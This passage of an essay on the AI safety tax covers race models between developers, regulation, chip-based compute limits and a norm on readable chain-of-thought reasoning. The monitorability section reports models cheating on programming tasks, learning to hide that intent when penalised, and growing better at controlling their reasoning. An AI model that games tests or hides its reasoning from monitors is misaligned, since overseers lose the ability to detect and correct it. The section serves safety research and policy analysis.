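He acknowledges that his definition leaves part of the problem unsolved. A careful developer could meet it and still be too late if less careful rivals already had much more power, or if its method couldn't keep pace in a continuing race. In a close race, an adequate method might have to cost almost nothing, while a developer with a long lead could use a much more expensive one.

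Carlsmith's standard is better for deciding whether a method was good enough. But a researcher choosing a project today doesn't know how close the race will be when the method is ready. A researcher who uses Christiano's standard doesn't have to guess, but may reject a method that would have been adequate.

### How Google DeepMind applies the argument

In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues accept much of what Christiano said about competition but do not adopt his conclusion. They say governance is at least as important as the technical work they describe, and they call for broad agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom. They also concentrate on safety measures that fit easily into how developers already build AI.

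That last preference looks like Christiano's demand for competitive methods, but their reason is different. They think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they want measures that developers can introduce quickly if the need arises. A method that is cheap to run could still fail to meet this requirement because it needs ten more years of research. They think such long-term research deserves funding, but that it shouldn't be a leading developer's main plan.

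They also expect any radically different kind of AI to be at a disadvantage. Companies have spent heavily on chips and data centres suited to current methods and trained a large workforce to use them. A non-agentic system that starts from an ordinary language model could reuse most of this, while one built on new principles might have to do without much of it. They expect most investment to stay with current methods, although the rising cost of these methods could eventually push investors towards cheaper alternatives.

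Even they think some safety measures would sacrifice too much. Removing a dangerous ability from a model entirely would be ideal, they say, but researchers haven't found a dependable way to do it, and it might damage too many legitimate uses. They are more open to "bounded autonomy", which means making AI more like a tool or service that carries out well-defined tasks with limited resources. This adds some overhead because a person has to give the instructions, but they argue that it sacrifices fairly little, since work such as finding cures for diseases needs great expertise but rarely full autonomy.

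This judgement is notable because the company has strong reasons to care about competition, but it gives no measurement of what users would lose. Bounded autonomy would fail Christiano's test unless its overhead shrank as a share of the total cost. Google DeepMind's researchers still consider it worth pursuing. They need their approach to work only for the next several stages of AI development, not for arbitrarily powerful AI, and they expect to revise it as they learn more.

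## How competition affects what developers spend on safety

Christiano and Carlsmith disagree partly about how developers respond to one another. Economists and game theorists study this with simplified models, in which a few players each choose how careful to be and a formula determines who wins, what each player earns and whether a disaster occurs. In most of these models, researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

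### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work follows *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), which describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Complete safety therefore lowers a team's score by one point, which is the safety tax in this model.

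A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams, none of them knows how capable anyone is, and all have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, the team has added ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

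ε × s × e / μ = ε / n, which gives s = μ / (e × n)

If the answer is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, each team instead chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ, and the enmity between teams, e. The runner-up could overtake only by lowering its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e before the runner-up would do better by overtaking. At an enmity of 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent risk of disaster.

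The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 2. The last column uses the same formulas for a case where complete safety subtracts only a tenth of a point.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams | Five teams, with 90% lower safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | under 0.1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that risk rises when an industry's resources are divided among more companies,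 because each company shifts spending from safety to speed.

Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when they don't know how capable any team is, including their own. A team that knows the race is close also knows that a small cut in safety could decide it.

Information also affects how low the safety tax has to be. If five teams know nothing, cutting the tax by 60 percent is enough to eliminate the risk. If they know everything, a 90 percent cut still leaves a 12 percent risk, because in about 23 percent of races the two best teams are less than a tenth of a point apart. Today's leading developers are close in capability, and many of their test scores are public. In this model, those conditions favour Christiano's demand for methods with almost no safety tax.

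### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

A team in *Racing to the Precipice* can't buy more safety without falling behind. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy as much compute as they like at a price r and split it between performance and safety. Writing X_p for the compute a developer spends on performance and X_s for the compute it spends on safety, the two outputs are:

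performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the developer is, while α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to extra compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer causes no disaster, so an s of 9 means odds of nine to one.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner receives a prize of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss. In the main version, any developer can cause the disaster, not only the winner.

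When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes AI safer if θ is less than α/β and more dangerous if θ is greater. To see why, suppose α and β are both one half, and a fall in price leads a developer with odds of nine to one to buy four times as much compute for each purpose. Its performance doubles. The extra safety compute would also double its odds of avoiding disaster, but the better performance divides them by 2^θ. The result depends on θ:

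- If θ is 0, the odds improve to 18 to one and the risk falls from 10 percent to about 5 percent.
- If θ is 1, the risk stays at 10 percent.
- If θ is 2, the odds worsen to 4.5 to one and the risk rises to about 18 percent.

Real developers don't have to increase both kinds of spending equally, but Jensen and colleagues found the same threshold when they calculated what developers would choose.

This threshold coincides with Christiano's test. If a developer multiplies its performance compute by c, it must multiply its safety compute by c^(θβ/α) to stay equally safe. When θ is below α/β, safety takes a shrinking share of total compute, so the method passes his test and cheaper compute helps. When θ is above α/β, safety takes a growing share, and developers respond to cheaper compute by accepting less safety. Christiano's test is therefore useful even to someone who thinks society would accept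 a large tax, because it identifies the methods for which cheaper compute won't reduce safety.

A government or cloud provider could also give just one developer cheap compute. A large enough discount makes disaster as unlikely as one wants, because the favoured developer can win easily and spend its remaining resources on safety. This assumes that the prize is fixed, so a developer with no serious rival has no reason to keep improving its AI. A small discount can be worse than none, because the other developer may spend less on safety to keep up.

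Even a discount for the more careful developer can backfire. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen suggests that careful developers sacrifice less safety under pressure, so relieving the pressure on their reckless rivals can be better. His summary of the model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing compute prices is not an especially promising policy. He thinks a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably be much better.

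Jensen and colleagues checked these results on many combinations of numbers but did not prove them. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as language models get larger, but good behaviour in a chatbot is weak evidence of how agents that might resist control would behave.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

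If two developers can each only rush or hold back, it matters most whether holding back is the better choice when the other does it too. In a prisoner's dilemma it isn't, because each developer does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither rushed.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Suppose weapons cost 1 to build, and a country that has them can take 2 from a country that doesn't. A country gains 1 by building alone and loses 2 if only its rival builds. If both build, each loses 1. Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

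In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone. Each prefers the stag if the other will help, but would rather hunt rabbits than wait for a stag alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting rabbits separately are both stable outcomes, so what each hunter does depends on what he expects the other to do.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race between countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country cares more about being ahead than about safety, and alignment work slows it down, so each does as little of that work as it can.

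Carlsmith argues in a 2026 essay that the race could instead be a stag hunt. In his example, you think there is a 50 percent chance of human extinction if you alone rush to build superintelligence, and a 60 percent chance if your rival does. If neither of you rushes, the chance is 10 percent. If your rival rushes, you have a strong reason to rush too, since you trust your own AI slightly more and prefer to be in charge. But if your rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, which may outweigh the benefit of winning.

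Some company leaders have described their preferences in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement. In a pure stag hunt, reliable information about the other side's plans would be enough to secure a pause without enforcement.

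### How much tax restraint can survive

Whether Carlsmith's example is a stag hunt depends on how much the players value each outcome. As an illustration with invented values, suppose each player values a world order led by itself at 1, a shared order at 0.7, an order led by its rival at 0.3, and extinction at 0. Each player also sees the risks as Carlsmith describes them, so each trusts its own AI slightly more than its rival's. Multiplying each value by the chance of survival gives your expected payoff:

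| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| You rush | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.31 |

If both developers rush, each is equally likely to be first, so each has an expected payoff of 0.31, the average of 0.50 and 0.12. A developer does better by rushing if its rival rushes (0.31 versus 0.12) and by holding back if its rival holds back (0.63 versus 0.50). Mutual rushing and mutual restraint are therefore both stable.

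Now suppose the safe route has a tax that forfeits a fraction f of the shared order's value, perhaps because non-agentic AI produces less wealth. Mutual restraint remains stable only if:

0.63 × (1 − f) ≥ 0.50, which means f ≤ 1 − 0.50/0.63 ≈ 0.21

Above about 21 percent, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Both players would still rather both hold back than both rush, but each would break a promise to hold back unless somebody enforced it. Above about 51 percent, mutual restraint is worth less than the 0.31 they expect from a race, so they wouldn't want an agreement.

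The tax also matters below 21 percent, because players rarely know what their rivals will do. A higher tax means that you need to be more confident in your rival before holding back is the better choice:

| Value forfeited to the tax | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 20% | 98% |
| More than 21% | No confidence is enough |

So a lower tax makes coordination easier to sustain, even if researchers never get it close to zero. The exact threshold isn't reliable, because mutual restraint would be unstable even with no tax if the players valued the shared order at 0.55 instead of 0.7.

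The illustration also assumes that both players estimate the risks correctly. A government that thinks its own AI has only a 30 percent risk of causing extinction expects 0.70 from rushing alone, so it will rush even if its rival holds back and restraint carries no penalty. Carlsmith warns that such players can make the situation worse than a prisoner's dilemma. A player who thinks the danger is imaginary may not want an agreement, even one that binds everyone.

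Restraint is also harder with more players. With one rival and a 10 percent tax, you need to be 74 percent confident that the rival won't rush. With four rivals who decide independently, and the same payoffs if any of them rushes, you need to be about 93 percent confident in each.

### Races that unfold over time

In the illustration, each side chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. In a real race, developers can watch one another and adjust their speed, but a developer may discover too late that its rival never slowed down.

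Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race already under way, in which each player expects the other to press ahead and the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would harm both players equally no matter who caused it, so the harm cancels out when they compare going first with going second. They therefore deploy AI as early as they would without the danger, even if their expected payoff is negative. Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe wouldn't deter them, and suggests making developers liable for the damage or requiring the winner to share the prize.

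*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. According to Tan's summary, mutual restraint becomes stable when the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The players in the paper's model decide before the race begins.

Both results are consistent with Carlsmith's example. If your rival is rushing, you face a 60 percent risk even if you hold back, so you have no more reason to hold back when extinction would be worse. If your rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so you have more reason not to rush the worse extinction would be. Tan's pessimism therefore depends on assuming that the rival is already committed to rushing.

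*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances at a constant fraction g of AI's maximum development speed. Disaster is possible only while the best AI is ahead of safety research, and the companies can avoid it by "pacing", or developing AI no faster than safety research advances.

If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is high, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. In between, both are stable, as in a stag hunt. The boundaries of this middle range are:

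(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

Suppose a company's own progress raises its profits at rate α = 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate β = 1, and the danger is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If safety research moves at half the maximum speed of AI, pacing is stable once the rate of disaster reaches 0.5. If it moves at nine tenths of that speed, a rate of 0.1 is enough, because companies give up less by pacing when safety research is faster. This supports the conclusion that a lower safety tax makes restraint easier. But a low tax doesn't guarantee that companies will slow down, because racing can also remain stable.

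Pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest models, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing can be sustained only if new models become public soon enough.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, who found that more information increased the danger. But the teams in their model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to what others do. When companies can respond, openness lets them slow down together and stop cooperating with any company that cheats. Jensen and colleagues also cite later work in which publishing capabilities usually reduced the risk, except in very hostile races where cutting corners on safety almost guaranteed victory.

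Openness can still do harm when companies only partly trust each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops cannot start again, and its rival may never stop. Each company therefore has a reason to wait until it sees the other stop, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. At moderate levels of trust, better monitoring can thus discourage companies from stopping early, although very fast monitoring restores their incentive to do so. With low trust, the companies in the model always race until disaster strikes.

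*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies during the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the companies race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule limits the share of compute that each company can use to make AI more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, so the benefit is much smaller.

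Gan also considers a rule that raises the share of compute every company must spend on safety from 5 to 25 percent but still lets companies race. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. Making every company spend more compute on safety may therefore achieve far less than a rule that also gives safety research more time.

These figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability research. In his model, no strength of competition would make them spend half their compute this way if the race took less than about 13 months.

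### Experiments with human players

Players in these models calculate perfectly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave, using 338 participants recruited online and put in pairs. Each person ran an imaginary company and repeatedly chose between safe development, which advanced it one step, and unsafe development, which advanced it one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, for someone who had chosen it every round.

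Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival had done so. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of playing unsafe next were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, but the evidence for this was weaker.

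The link between a player's choice and its rival's fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player has the same reason to rush whatever the other does. But the researchers found this link only after their planned tests had failed, and it doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's. In addition, a reckless player could ruin only itself, whereas in Carlsmith's example one side's recklessness can kill everyone.

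*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with language models as players and added versions with more than two companies. The language models played more extreme strategies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human players.

In the original experiment, safe development was always a third slower than unsafe development, so the results can't show whether people would have been more careful if the slowdown had been smaller.

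## The argument that rules and norms can carry costly designs

A company that is the only one using a design that is a third slower will probably lose, but if every company has to use it, none falls behind the others. People who favor relying on rules conclude that the size of a safety tax matters less than whether rivals share it.

### What sharing a cost changes

Suppose two AI companies' systems score 100 and 90 on some measure of capability, and a safer design lowers any system's score by 40 percent. If only the leader uses it, the leader drops to 60 while its rival stays at 90. If both use it, they score 60 and 54, so the leader stays ahead.

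Now add a foreign company that doesn't have to follow the rule and scores 50. With a tax of 40 percent the leader is still ahead, but at 50 percent the foreign company draws level. If B is the best score among companies that must obey the rule, before the tax, and U is the best among those that needn't, the largest tax the rule can carry before an outsider takes the lead is:

1 − U/B

If the outsider scored 98 instead of 50, the limit would be 2 percent. A rule can therefore sustain a very large tax if it covers every serious rival, but almost none if it misses a close competitor.

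The same rule can also cost some companies more than others. Many proposals require a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. A safety case that costs $50 million to prepare would be 5 percent of a $1 billion project but half of a $100 million one. A ban on agents would hurt a company that sells agents more than one that sells a search engine.

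A sacrifice isn't worthwhile just because everyone shares it. Everyone still loses whatever the more capable AI would have done for them, and a larger loss makes cheating more tempting, as in the stag hunt. Carlsmith estimates how long a perfectly enforced delay would be worthwhile. He puts the average person's risk of dying at 0.75 percent a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI (one that destroys humanity's future) at 0.1 percent a year, and supposes that safe superintelligence would remove both. On these assumptions, delay is worthwhile if each year lowers the risk of losing control of AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks this would be easy to achieve for years, though perhaps not for decades. By Carlsmith's account, Bostrom favours a delay of a few years at most, counting only the interests of people alive today.

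### A national licence

A government can spread the burden of safety across all the companies in its territory by requiring a licence. Carlsmith thinks this is a natural job for governments, which exist partly to solve coordination problems that private companies won't solve themselves. He would make it illegal to take the next dangerous step in AI development until a neutral third party had certified the company's safety case, which should be at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. The third party would see the company's secrets but wouldn't compete with it, so the market could otherwise carry on as before. He is more hopeful about this than about restraint between countries, but still "fairly pessimistic".

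The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a scheme that would favour "tool AI" by law. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that combine autonomy (acting without much human oversight), generality (handling a wide range of tasks) and intelligence (matching human experts). The requirements depend on how many of these properties a system has:

| Strong in | Before training | Before release |
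|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| One | Nothing | Possibly a safety case |
| Two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, human control and a permanent off switch |
| Any, if above a cap on computing power | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A brilliant, general-purpose oracle is strong in two respects, so its developer would still need a safety case and audits. The developer of an agent with the same abilities would face a much heavier burden. The oracle becomes the better business once the extra burden on the agent exceeds the oracle's safety tax.

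Aguirre would begin with liability, because legislators can clarify it without first writing detailed technical standards. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they weren't at fault. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could claim an exemption and face only ordinary liability. Suppose an agent would earn $500 million a year more than an oracle, but has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damages are $1 billion a year, so the oracle is more profitable. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $20 billion, it expects to pay only $200 million a year, and the agent is more profitable. Aguirre would also make executives personally liable for gross negligence and, most importantly, let judges halt dangerous projects, since nobody can sue after a catastrophe that kills everyone.

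Aguirre's cap on computing power works differently, because it would make enormous neural networks illegal. He concedes that a system people can follow, built from several limited parts, may take more engineering than a single enormous network. Prohibiting the best unsafe alternative reduces the safety tax even if the safe system doesn't improve.

Aguirre doesn't expect people to give up much. He considers it a real loss that curing every disease would take longer, but he thinks scientists with powerful tools could achieve most of what people want from AGI. Carlsmith guesses that the sacrifice would be greater, and warns advocates not to play it down.

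### Rivals abroad

A national licence can impose only as much safety overhead as the country's lead allows. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and foreign developers are four months behind, the government could require safety measures that multiply the compute needed for training by roughly 2.5 before those developers caught up.

Aguirre's first reply is to make restraint conditional. The United States would stop the largest training runs, urge other countries to do the same, and warn that it might lift the pause if they refused. He also questions whether the race is worth winning, because he thinks nobody could control a superintelligence. On this view, a race between the United States and China would only decide which country fell to superintelligence first.

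That second reply holds only if no government could control superintelligence. If one could, falling behind might leave an authoritarian rival permanently dominant. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this possibility. He counts the loss of a democratic country's lead as a real drawback of restraint, though he doesn't conclude that restraint is wrong.

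A country can reach some foreign companies by applying its rules to everyone who sells there. Regulators can demand a safety case before a product goes on sale and fine or exclude sellers that don't comply. A foreign company will comply as long as the market is worth more to it than the cost of complying, and will leave otherwise. A company that complies may still sell an unsafe version everywhere else.

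Market rules have a more serious gap when the danger arises before a sale, because a developer could run a powerful agent inside its own laboratory without offering it to customers. Aguirre makes a similar complaint about the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI that companies provide in Europe but does little to stop them from developing AGI elsewhere. The Act also exempts military AI.

### Limits checked through chips

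To close these gaps, governments would have to agree on limits and check one another's compliance. Most proposals focus on the specialised chips needed to train and run advanced AI, because only a few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of these chips, using machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

Aguirre would cap training at 10^27 arithmetic operations and running speed at 10^20 operations a second. No model had used that much compute in training when he wrote in March 2025. Training compute has since grown about fivefold a year, so models already on sale may exceed the training cap.

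Manufacturers could build much of the checking into the chips. An inspector can tell roughly where a chip is by timing its signed reply to a message. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the inspector. Manufacturers could also design chips to connect only with approved partners, which would limit the size of a cluster, or to stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing permission. Countries that joined the agreement would refuse to sell advanced chips to those that didn't.

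The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants governments to use such controls to stop frontier AI development altogether. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research proposes that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous projects and verify that nobody has restarted them. Governments could build it before agreeing that a halt was necessary, and an AI disaster might then persuade them to use it, though MIRI would prefer not to wait for one. Narrow AI for problems such as medical research could continue during the halt.

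MIRI rejects three alternatives to a halt: a US government race to superintelligence, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. It considers the risk of losing control of AI unacceptable in each. A halt could in principle impose the largest tax, because people would give up every benefit of more powerful AI for as long as it lasted.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the chip limits. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, Carlsmith calculates that a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would need about four and a half years. At the tenfold yearly gain that Ho considers most likely, the first project would need only one year and the second two. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers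 also need chips for experiments. MIRI proposes slowing it further by restricting the publication of certain algorithms and steering key researchers towards safer work.

Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful about decades. A few years would be enough for a non-agentic design if researchers can quickly reduce its tax, but not if it will always be much less capable than an agent.

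Chip limits also restrict a large non-agentic oracle just as much as a large agent, because counting operations doesn't reveal whether a system pursues goals. To treat them differently, inspectors would need to examine the software, and developers would have to reveal some of their secrets. If Chinese inspectors reviewed an American safety case, the American government would probably assume that it would reach Beijing. Carlsmith considers this a major obstacle to approving new systems under a treaty. Governments may therefore find it easier to agree to stop than to proceed with only non-agentic designs.

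### The norm on readable reasoning

A professional norm applies only to people who accept it, and they can abandon it without breaking the law. One such norm concerns reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer or act. A person or another AI system can read this text for signs of trouble. The models are often agents, but the norm is still a good test of how much developers will give up without a law.

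The argument draws heavily on an OpenAI experiment from March 2025. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes models that wrote "Let's hack" before cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, the models learned to hide their intentions but kept cheating. A developer that trains against bad reasoning may therefore lose the warning without fixing the behaviour.

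*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) asks developers to measure how well people can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when training and releasing models. Its co-authors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, writing as individuals. The paper suggests that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if further training made its reasoning harder to monitor, or reconsider an architecture that hides the reasoning. But it doesn't say how much performance a developer should be willing to lose. It also warns against firm commitments, because directly supervising a model's reasoning might sometimes improve the model's alignment enough to justify making the reasoning a little harder to monitor.

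Not penalizing a model's chain of thought is cheap, but keeping it readable can be expensive. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI found that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more compute, which makes every answer more expensive.

Having to reason in words also limits a model. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that a typical model processes information through perhaps 100 layers, then has to turn the result into text before it can think further. A method called recurrence instead feeds the model's internal numbers straight back into the first layer. This allows longer and subtler thinking, but researchers can't yet read those numbers reliably.

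By October 2026 OpenAI had changed its architecture so that models could think for longer before writing each piece of their reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*. The change seems to make the models more capable and may make them harder to monitor. After reports of the technique, Gary Marcus (2026) had accused OpenAI in *Red Alert* of being about to cross a safety red line. OpenAI could make this change without penalising a model's reasoning, so it could follow the easy part of the norm while giving up much of what the norm was supposed to protect.

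OpenAI's own tests also show newer models controlling their reasoning more often. In March, The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking altered its reasoning as instructed only 0.3 percent of the time. In a later test with shorter passages, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 percent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily hide anything, and Astra produced about half as many serious warning signs as Sol in a simulation of internal coding work. But Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

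Outsiders could check part of the norm easily. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using an ordinary language model to score how understandable a chain of thought is and how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. Checking how a company trains its models is harder and depends on what its employees can safely report.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had co-written the 2025 paper and had raised concerns about keeping models' reasoning readable. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute its account. Understanding AI argues that even if OpenAI is right, the company's remaining employees have reason to wonder whether they can speak up safely.

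In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a much more demanding proposal, that developers commit to common limits on their models until they reached a safety milestone, such as finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. OpenAI's leaders were willing to consider a large sacrifice if their rivals made it too, as the shared-cost argument predicts. But Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date.

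He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), where lower scores are better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. If two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the second scores 20 percent lower per token on the logarithmic scale Pachocki uses. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but companies would still need a test passage that none of their models was trained on.

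Researchers might also make readable reasoning easier to preserve. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This stage improved monitoring in all three models whose reasoning had, in different ways, become harder to monitor. A norm against any training on the chain of thought would forbid this method, but a norm against only punishing bad thoughts would allow it.

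### Defining non-agentic AI in law

Legislators would face a similar wording problem if they tried to favour non-agentic AI. Aguirre counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can carry out complex, many-step tasks without much human oversight, or if someone could easily make it do so. The second condition is necessary because a programmer can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out its answers. But the condition could cover almost any capable general-purpose model. Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that nobody could easily make autonomous.

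He puts the burden of proof in borderline cases on the developer. A company that wants lighter treatment for a passive system has to show that the system is passive, and an approved auditor or agency decides. The law then doesn't need a perfect definition, although the decisions will be only as good as the tests available to the auditors.

Governments could also regulate what a system does, whether or not anyone calls it an agent. For example, they could require human approval before it spends money. Companies could easily record that a person clicked "approve", but inspectors would struggle to tell whether the person had thought about it. Aguirre himself fears that people using very capable systems will do little more than click "yes".

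### Rules slower than the technology

The European Union took about three and a half years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it would increase about 13,000-fold in that time. Any rule that described a particular kind of model would probably be out of date before it took effect.

This is partly why Aguirre wants to start with liability, and why MIRI wants to build the off switch before governments agree to use it. Legislators could also let an agency adjust the technical limits. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the agency would have to lower a training cap of 10^27 operations to about 1.1 × 10^26 within two years to keep capabilities constant, or to 10^25 if they improve tenfold a year. Each reduction would affect more companies and cheaper equipment, so Aguirre expects caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade.

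### Power in the hands of the enforcer

Carlsmith worries most that restraint will concentrate power. He is less concerned about ordinary national regulation, because regulators don't have to own what they regulate. The U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft without building any. There is no comparable neutral body between countries, so the power to approve AI could easily end up with a single international project or a dominant country that also builds it.

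MIRI accepts that any safe path gives fewer people control over AI. It thinks the danger of permanent authoritarian rule is relatively low if countries build the off switch together, and greater if one country imposes a halt after winning the race. Aguirre suggests chips could require permission from several authorities. If three out of five had to agree, no single government could keep a system running or shut it down. He concedes his plan would look a lot like nationalising computation within each country, but thinks that would be far safer than nationalising the most powerful AI.

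Monitoring algorithms would require more intrusive powers than monitoring chips, because a few researchers with a new idea are easier to hide than a large data centre. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research frightening in itself. The longer a restriction lasted, the more surveillance governments would need. This gives them a reason to prefer, among costly designs, those whose extra cost researchers expect to reduce soon.

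## Whether costly designs help only where coordination already works

If a government can make every AI company use a design that halves the performance of its systems, it can probably also order them to stop building dangerous systems altogether. If it can do neither, companies will ignore the design and build agents. Either way, the design seems to make no difference.

But between these two cases, governments might be able to impose a substantial cost on AI companies but be unable or unwilling to halt the development of powerful AI. A costly design could matter a great deal in that situation, so its value depends largely on how likely the situation is.

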